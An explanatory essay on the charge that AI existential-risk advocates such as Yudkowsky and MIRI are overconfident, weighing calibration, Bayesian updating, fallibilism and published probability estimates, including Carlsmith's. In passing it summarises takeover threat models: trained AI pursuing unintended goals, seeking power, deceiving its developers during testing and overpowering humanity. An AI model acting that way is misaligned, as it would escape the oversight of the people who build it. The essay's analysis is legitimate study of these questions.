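# The charge that AI existential-risk advocates are overconfident, and their reply

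## What the advocates claim and what they are accused of

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. In 2023, many senior researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

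In this dispute, an advocate is anyone who argues publicly that existential risk from AI deserves major action, whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%. Journalists, philosophers and, quite often, other advocates have accused the more pessimistic advocates of overconfidence. Many advocates reply that they may well be wrong, but that if people underestimate the risk, nobody might survive to correct the mistake.

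Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out true. Overconfidence means holding a credence higher, or a range narrower, than one's evidence supports. Measuring calibration takes many predictions, but human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast. Critics who want to check an advocate's calibration therefore have to look at that person's other predictions.

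### The thesis has an "if" in it

The most confident pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively a co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title more or less literally. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

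The advocates argue, roughly, that engineers don't write a modern AI's behaviour line by line but run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. They say that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, in the sense that a chess engine pursues a win. Those goals will probably be strange proxies for what the trainers wanted, much as a human taste for ice cream is for what evolution selected. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have little use for humans and would easily beat them in a conflict, and humanity would have to solve these problems on the first try that matters.

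Every step of that is open to dispute, but the conclusion is a conditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, spells out the conditions in square brackets in his *Book Review* (if anyone builds superintelligence, under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques) and then says he would add "probably" before "dies". The probability that everyone dies *if* someone builds superintelligence this way is a different quantity from the probability that everyone dies. To get from one to the other you have to multiply by the chance that someone builds it:

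P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction if built)

Two hypothetical people could give the same probability of extinction on a survey while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is to be built and how likely it would be to kill everyone. One thinks it would be 95% likely to kill everyone, but she expects governments to ban it in time and gives only a 10% chance that anyone will build it. Ignoring other causes of extinction, her probability is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The other is 95% sure that someone will build it but gives only a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, so his probability is 0.95 × 0.10, which is also 9.5%. If the ban then collapsed and both came to think superintelligence 90% likely, her figure would rise to 85.5% and his would fall to 9%.

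MIRI's estimate comes with a different condition from the book's. In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond soon with aggressive policy. The estimate therefore combines the belief that companies will build superintelligence if nobody stops them with the belief that it will kill everyone once they have. A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them, so the leadership must consider each more than 90% likely. They attach no date to the figure.

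Yudkowsky has also made unconditional predictions. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and called survival "unattainable". According to Kraus, he also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. By the arithmetic above, a figure that high requires near-certainty both that superintelligence would be lethal and that someone will build it within Roose's lifetime. Pointing out that the thesis is conditional is a fair defence of the book against readers who take it as a flat prophecy, but it doesn't justify the 99.5% figure.

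### What other people estimate

Many people who call the risk serious give far lower numbers. The philosopher William MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%, "though it depends on what exactly you mean by that". He was responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Rob Bensinger defended MIRI's position. In the same response, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1–40% as an example. The different conditions attached to the numbers explain only part of the gap between him and MIRI. MacAskill also finds nothing in Bensinger's arguments to show that alignment is so hard that takeover is overwhelmingly likely.

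More recent estimates also concern different events. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. A year earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% and thought an asteroid was more likely to wipe out humanity. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. A mean that far above the median usually comes from a minority of very high answers.

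The same person may give more than one figure. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50% but his all-things-considered estimate was 10–20%, so critics who call him overconfident need to specify which number they mean.

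Defining terms more clearly would probably not resolve much of the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI that guests had voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they collected 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions and paired them across speakers. The two conclusions directly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% when the topic was jobs. The two sides disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, but rarely about present facts. The study covers only one podcast and the reasons guests gave, which may differ from why they hold their beliefs. If the pattern holds more widely, looking up facts will not settle who is overconfident.

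### Five charges under one name

"Overconfident" covers at least five complaints, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest.

The bluntest charge is that advocates talk as if they could not be mistaken. Kraus makes a mild version of it. He argues that the case for doom depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are confident without having settled any of these questions. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that all the safety work now under way, including work with AI assistance, will fall short. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, points to Yudkowsky's mixed forecasting record and his habit of stating dramatic views with excessive confidence.

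False precision is a separate fault. Nielsen (2023) wrote up his thoughts on the risk as an imaginary interview because he felt that conventional essays "imply more confidence than warranted" in most discussions of it. Decimal places can have the same effect. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a range of 99.9% to 99.999999% for the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". People with low estimates also use decimals, as in Robins (2025), *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, though Robins immediately adds that he isn't confident he arrived at the right answer.

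Critics also complain that no evidence could count against the pessimists' story. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which appears among the critiques of the book in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. The last charge rests on Kraus's observation that Yudkowsky's pessimism hasn't changed since 2022, although much in AI has.

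| Charge | A critic who presses it | What would show it true |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming infallibility | Kraus | The advocate says the conclusion could not be mistaken, or reasons as if the chance of error were zero |
| A credence that is too high | MacAskill | The arguments, fairly weighed, support a lower number, or the advocate's other predictions come true less often than their stated confidence implies |
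| False precision | Nielsen | The advocate cannot defend the stated figure against a nearby one, or it shifts a lot under small changes of assumption |
| A claim that cannot be tested | Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu | The advocate can name no obtainable observation that would count against the claim |
| Failure to revise | Kraus | Events occur that the advocate's view made unlikely, and the advocate's credence does not move |

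An advocate can easily be guilty of one of these charges and not the others. Someone who gives the thesis 99% may well be too confident, but they aren't claiming to be infallible, since they allow a 1% chance of being wrong. Someone who gives it 20% may still hold that estimate in a way that no evidence could change. A person whose credence hasn't moved in four years may be stubborn, or may have seen nothing in that time that their view failed to predict. Which is true of Yudkowsky depends on what he expected AI to look like by now, and we can't learn that from Kraus's remark alone.

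Even if all five charges were true, that would not make the thesis false. In his *Guardian* review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) writes that you can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". He adds that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book, so they should watch their own reasoning as well.

### The reply

Advocates usually reply that they may be wrong, but that if the optimists are wrong, the error may be irreversible. Engineers normally get new technology to work by letting it fail and fixing what broke, and MIRI argues that nobody can rely on this "when the cost of some mistakes is an extinction event". In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that shares the book's title, Adler illustrates the point with the Mars Polar Lander, which was apparently lost because its engineers had not perfectly anticipated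 the conditions it would meet. The loss cost more than a hundred million dollars, but NASA went on to land other spacecraft on Mars.

The two halves of the reply address different charges, though people tend to offer them together as one answer. Saying "we may be wrong" answers only the charge of claiming infallibility. Fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be mistaken, is compatible with a credence of 99%, so the admission leaves open whether 99% is the right number. Admitting possible error is also different from revising a belief, since a person can concede for twenty years that they might be mistaken and never change their mind.

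Irreversibility can make the exact credence matter less, though it can't show that a credence of 95% is justified. If a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify drastic precautions, then a critic who argues the number down from 95% to 10% has won the argument about overconfidence without showing that the precautions are unnecessary. Irreversibility also weakens the complaint about testing, since nobody should wait for the one observation that would settle the matter, but it doesn't excuse a failure to name less decisive ones. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky's confidence is premature but accepts that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

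It is a mistake to defend the claim that "everyone dies" by arguing only that the risk is serious. Bensinger argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything that has to go right will, which leaves at least a 10% chance that racing to build superintelligence brings the world to ruin. MacAskill replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky and Soares are not arguing for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he was not arguing against one. Bensinger's argument, if it works, is a good reason for alarm, but it does not support "everyone dies". An advocate who claimed only what the argument supports would have little to fear from the charge of overconfidence.

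Some people also dispute the warning that the error may be irreversible. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with LeCun's and found that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI's capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy assumes that humanity gets no second chance with existential risks, while LeCun assumes that every technological breakthrough has brought countermeasures, in a continuing contest between threats and defenses. To someone who agrees with LeCun, the possibility of an irreversible error is another pessimistic forecast that advocates have to argue for.

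## Infallibility, certainty and probability

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguishes feeling sure of a doctrine, however strongly, from assuming infallibility. People assume infallibility, in his sense, when they undertake "to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the opposing case.

Mill accepts that we have to act on opinions that may be wrong. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on the strength of such opinions, and people who never acted on them would never do anything. But he rejects the argument that a government may therefore also suppress doctrines it feels sure are harmful. He sees a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent anyone from trying. People can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience,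 and he thinks we can rely on human judgment only while we keep the means of correcting it at hand.

By this standard, even the most confident AI pessimists aren't claiming infallibility. Yudkowsky and Soares put their case in a book, reviewers attacked it, and Bensinger argued with MacAskill about it in public. A ban on building superintelligence wouldn't break Mill's rule either, because everyone would remain free to argue that it was a mistake. The ban would, however, rule out one kind of experience that might prove its critics right. An advocate would break the rule by telling critics to keep quiet on the grounds that doubting the danger is dangerous. Mill argues that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth, so anyone who silences criticism for the public good is still claiming to be infallible about what is useful.

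Mill also observed that everyone knows they can err, but "few think it necessary to take any precautions against their own fallibility". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "fallibilism" in the late nineteenth century, made the same complaint about men of action, who readily grant that all opinions are fallible but make an exception of their own. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he argues that we reason by judging a whole collection from a sample. The rest of the collection may be quite different from the sample, so reasoning can never give us absolute certainty or exactness.

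Peirce's fallibilism still allows for knowledge and high confidence. He says it would be a misunderstanding to think that twice two is probably not four. He only advises against betting a whole fortune against one cent that it is four, since you might be hypnotised or briefly insane, and you would eventually lose if you kept making such bets. For any truth of science, he sets the limit at odds of about a million million to one. A credence of 99% amounts to odds of only 99 to one, far below that limit. Peirce is much less tolerant of exact figures. Yampolskiy's upper estimate of 99.999999% puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one in a hundred million, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could establish that chance so precisely.

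According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher of science treated feelings of certainty as a matter for psychology and held that all scientific knowledge is provisional, like a building on piles driven into a swamp just deep enough to carry it for now. He also preferred theories with more content because they are easier to test, even though the added content makes them less probable. A follower of Popper could welcome the pessimists' thesis that "everyone dies" as a bold conjecture and still refuse to assign it a 99% probability, though whether anyone can test the thesis is a separate question.

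### What a credence of 99% allows

Many other fallibilists do use probabilities. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fallibilism as the view that we can assert a scientific theory only as having some probability of being true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the new credence in a claim H after some evidence E comes in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

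If someone's credence in H is exactly 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the last term disappears. The right-hand side then equals 1 for any E that is possible under H. No evidence can lower a credence of 1, so it is the closest thing in probability theory to a claim of infallibility.

Evidence can change any credence short of 1, and the calculation is easier in odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 99% is 99 to 1. You update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an observation is 99 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1/99, and odds of 99 to 1 become 1 to 1, or 50%. For someone who began at 99.99%, the same observation lowers the odds from 9,999 to 1 to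 101 to 1, which is still about 99%. The table adds a second, independent observation of equal strength.

| Starting credence | Starting odds | After one such observation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 99.999999% | about 100 million to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 100% | no finite odds | 100% | 100% |

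One defence of the highest estimates is that 99% isn't an extreme credence. On a logarithmic scale of odds, where equal steps represent equal weights of evidence, 99% is about halfway between 50% and 99.99%, and people hold many everyday beliefs more firmly. The defence is correct about revision, because a single very surprising piece of evidence could move someone from 99% back to about 50%.

But reaching 99% takes strong evidence. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence 99 times likelier if the thesis is true than if it is false, and someone who starts at 10% needs evidence 891 times likelier. We have evidence like that for most of the everyday beliefs we hold above 99%, and hardly any well-informed people dispute them. The pessimists' thesis is different. Christiano, who takes the danger very seriously, put extinction at only about 20% (for a question that was not quite the same). So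 although 99% would be a modest credence for the claim that Paris is in France, it is very high for a forecast that someone like Christiano thinks is probably false.

The same arithmetic explains how people can keep admitting that they may be wrong without ever revising their view. A credence of 99% can fall only if the person holding it thinks that some observation would be more likely if the claim were false. If an advocate says, whenever an AI system behaves well in a safety test, that a dangerous system would have behaved just as well, her likelihood ratio is 1, and her credence will stay at 99% however many tests the systems pass. She may be right about the tests, but if a pass is equally likely either way, so is a fail, and she can't count failed tests in her favour. An optimist who dismisses every failed test as a bug that somebody will soon fix has the same problem, and in practice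 both are as immovable as someone with a credence of 1.

Admitting a possible error should also affect the probability estimate. Suppose an advocate has an argument that, if sound, makes extinction certain, and she grants a 10% chance that it contains a serious flaw. If the argument is flawed, she would put the risk at 20%. Her overall credence should then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%. To reach 99%, she would have to put the chance of a serious flaw at no more than 1.25%. An advocate who says 99% and adds that she could *easily* be wrong hasn't accounted for that possibility in her estimate.

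### The objection to any number at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they largely accept that people can put probabilities on unique events. But they think a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a figure like "10%" is not an explanation unless the forecaster can show where it came from. They know of three ways to convince a sceptic that a forecast is sound, and find that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

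One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that the problem is one of degree. Nothing quite like a Greek exit from the eurozone had happened before either, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock treats it as a case of a failed negotiation, or of a state withdrawing from an agreement.

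Another way to justify a probability is to deduce it from a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids even though nobody has seen a civilisation-ending impact. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to how often large ones happen, then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computation human-level AI would need, based on the assumption that it needs about as much as a brain and a guess at how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

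That leaves subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence about it is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (skilled general forecasters of the kind Tetlock studied) tried to persuade one another about existential risks. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons participants gave, and found mostly the sort of speculation that anybody might offer about superintelligent AI.

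Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can tell us whom to trust, partly because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Nobody would prepare for aliens just because a brilliant election forecaster said they would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters, one who always states the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. They conclude that no one can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

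I think the point about skill not carrying over is sound, but the conclusion about rare risks goes too far.

The required number is so large because only one event in a hundred falls in the range where the two forecasters differ. Suppose a critic looked only at the occasions when the cautious forecaster said 1%, and the true chance each time was one in a million. If 1% were right, about three of 300 independent events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be about 5%. A few hundred forecasts would therefore be enough to show that 1% was too high. The thought experiment is also about very low probabilities, so it doesn't defend someone who habitually says 95%.

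Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the scoring rule inflates estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of their range. But someone who gives equal weight to one in a million and 1% should say about 0.5%, because that is the chance of the event given what they know. In a footnote, they grant that the rule rewards reporting the mean. When a range covers several powers of ten, the mean will be near the top even if the forecaster is unbiased.

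### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's objection to forecasting history is broader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, but human society is not. History also depends on what people will discover, and no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

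*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional prediction, the form Popper approved of, whereas telling Kevin Roose that he has a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI is prophecy. But the conditional form alone wouldn't satisfy Popper, who thought that scientists derive such predictions from laws, and nobody has a tested law about what superintelligences do.

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, told the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could produce energy. Even if a magician had told them about it, they might have predicted that nuclear power would prevent global warming, and failed to foresee the environmental movement that turned against it. In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch says that where new knowledge will significantly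 affect a result, no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome". Walker asked him whether we should set priorities using numbers like the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, from all causes, in the next hundred years. "Basically, absolutely not," said Deutsch, although he made an exception for cases such as asteroid impacts, where a good explanation supplies the probability.

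The argument is weakest where it moves from saying we can't predict the content of a discovery to saying we can't estimate its probability. A drug company can't know what its next trial will find, but it can know roughly how often such trials fail. Deutsch could fairly answer that the invention of superintelligence, unlike a drug trial, is not a repeated event. But this is the problem of reference classes again, which makes probabilities harder to estimate in some cases than in others, not impossible to estimate in principle.

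Deutsch's argument also rules out confidence in optimistic predictions, including his own, because they concern a future that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. He told Walker that only the rapid growth of knowledge will rescue civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists, among the points from a Cambridge discussion with him, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent. In the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, he defends the view that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

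Deutsch can defend himself by saying that a conjecture drawn from a good explanation isn't a prophecy. He thinks that AGIs would be people, and his view of the risk presumably follows from that. But Yudkowsky and Soares also have an explanation, about how training gives an AI goals that nobody intended. We would have to compare the two explanations to choose between them, and a general rule against prophecy doesn't help with that. Deutsch does at least apply the rule to himself. When Walker reminded him that he had written in one of his books about humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch said that if he had phrased it as a prophecy, he was wrong.

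### Doing without numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they consider such restrictions "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commenting under their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Saying that restrictions would increase the risk requires some opinion about the risk both with and without them. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. This shows that they find some numbers more reasonable than others, though the threshold isn't an estimate of the risk.

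They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is defensible as a principle for making laws, but it doesn't make the low estimates more accurate.

In August 2024 the podcast Doom Debates answered the essay in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, calling it a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. That is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that no one has shown credences about unique events to be reliable enough to base policy on. They don't deny that a person can have such credences.

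A better reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. A government that weighs costs against expected losses and rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1%. A doctoral researcher whom Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter argues that people should care about P(doom) only as it relates to specific decisions, so the first step is to work out the threshold at which each decision would change. Often it would then be enough to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

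This argument works well against anyone who thinks that declining to give a number keeps them neutral, but it gives much less support to the numbers themselves. The government in the example has shown only that it acts as if the risk were under 1%, and it may have no good reason to. Another comment under the essay raises a further problem. An estimate has to assume something about precautions, but it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean, because AI companies try to make their systems controllable in the normal course of building a product. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating the policy they assume, as MIRI does when it gives its figure for a world without aggressive government action.

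Forecasters can also give a range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He preferred to show a whole distribution, in which the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%. A distribution can show differences that an average hides. Suppose one forecaster says 10% because several lines of evidence point there, while another says 10% because he is torn between 1% and 19%. They should make the same bet today, but one good experiment might change the second forecaster's estimate a lot and the first's hardly at all. Still, a range needs support just as a single number does, and it's hard to see how forecasters who can't justify a central estimate could justify the ends of a range.

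The lack of an agreed method for estimating the risk is most awkward for people with extreme estimates, such as 99% or LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%. LeCun's side could answer that predictions of the end of the world, like Narayanan and Kapoor's example of aliens arriving, deserve a credence near zero until someone produces strong evidence. The pessimists could answer that, unlike with AI, nobody is spending billions of dollars to bring the aliens here. The two sides start from different assumptions about what is normal, and neither assumption comes from a method that would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor.

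## Whether the arguments justify high confidence

Small doubts about the steps of an argument can add up and leave its conclusion in doubt. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies three premises that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends at length: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this is clearly doomed. The reviewer says the book also relies on two implicit premises that it barely argues for.

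The conjunctive objection to the pessimists' confidence is that, if their conclusion needs all five premises, its probability is the chance that all five are true together. If each premise is 90% likely, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Being 90% sure of the conclusion requires being about 98% sure of each premise, and being 99% sure requires about 99.8%.

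Yudkowsky and Soares would say that their premises are far less doubtful than that. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against a strong engine, where a human can't predict the engine's moves but can safely predict who will win. Someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing the details, just as a person with a lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing which numbers will come up.

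We can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose because nearly all the possible draws are losing ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, takes the core argument for the difficulty of alignment to start from our inability to predict what future AI systems will do. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, you also have to show that almost all the goals that training might plausibly produce would be deadly. Critics dispute this because developers don't choose goals at random. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution never tried to make humans avoid birth control, whereas developers will try to give AI friendly drives and will train it in many different environments. Bensinger answers that the comparison with evolution is only meant to illustrate how complex and contingent the link is between what a process selects for and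 what the resulting mind wants. That is a good reason to think the goals will be hard to predict, but it doesn't show that nearly all of them would be lethal. The reply to the book accepts that an AI takeover is plausible and rejects only the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the most careful attempt to assign probabilities to the steps of the argument. Carlsmith wrote it while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

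| By 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
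| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. One is that safe systems would be hard to build. He thought it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless an AI was successfully deceiving its developers. The other is that the damage would grow until humans lost control. He noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the end of human control. He thought the world might respond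 effectively at that point, though he was far from certain that it would.

The 5% allows for the chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, or will much want to, so it isn't an estimate of the book's thesis. Dividing out the first two premises, which cover those possibilities, gives about 10%. That is far below 90%, though the comparison is rough because Carlsmith's systems don't have to be superintelligent and his revised total would give a higher figure.

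Carlsmith was unsure of his own numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole, because detailed pictures of the future generally turn out wrong, often for reasons their authors never discussed, and because most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his credences but admitted this was difficult.

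In an appendix, Carlsmith recast the argument with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect his estimate, because he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version. He himself doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

### Five chances to survive

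Bentham's Bulldog arrived at a lower figure in his review of the book. He lists five ways in which humanity might escape, each estimated on the assumption that the others have failed. People might never build superintelligent agents (10%). Ordinary training might be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70%). If it isn't, more sophisticated alignment methods might work (70%). If they don't, a near miss might frighten people into shutting the technology down (60%). And a superintelligence might turn out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%). Disaster requires all five to fail:

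0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

He originally put the last chance at 30%, which makes the total 2.3%, but lowered it after learning that advanced AI models could probably run on a PC. He considers even 2.6% an insane risk for the world to take and wants much more work on alignment.

His review supports an estimate of about 2.6% for the risk from misaligned AI, but that estimate depends on some fairly optimistic numbers, above all the two at 70%. The review also supports the conclusion that nobody should be nearly certain of doom, which holds without those numbers. He notes that even a reader who thinks each stage is 90% likely to go wrong ends up with an overall risk of 59%.

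### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had objected to this way of reasoning long before the book came out. He discussed an example in *the multiple stage fallacy*, a Facebook post from early 2016. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1 in 64. By the time Yudkowsky wrote the post, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

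According to Yudkowsky, people who break an event into stages tend not to think through what the world would be like if the earlier stages had already happened. A candidate who has passed four stages against the odds is probably stronger than forecasters thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. People also forget that the same outcome may come about another way. And they prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. He thinks this last habit is especially dangerous for readers who have learned to fear overconfidence, because they hesitate to say 90% even when that is right.

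An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there are five stages, and the chance that each goes wrong depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is hard, which has an 80% chance of being true, each stage has a 95% chance of going wrong. If it is easy, each has a 20% chance. At the outset, then, each stage has an 80% chance of going wrong (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). Someone who multiplied five of these together would put the chance that all five go wrong at 33%. But once the first stage has gone wrong, alignment is more likely to be hard, so the chance for the second rises to 91%, and for the later ones to about 95%. The correct chance that all five go wrong is 62%.

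However, correlation can raise the total to at most 80% in this example, because the five stages can't all go wrong more often than any one of them does. A pessimist who gives one necessary step only an 80% chance can't use correlation to get to 95%. They have to defend a higher number for that step or show that disaster can happen without it.

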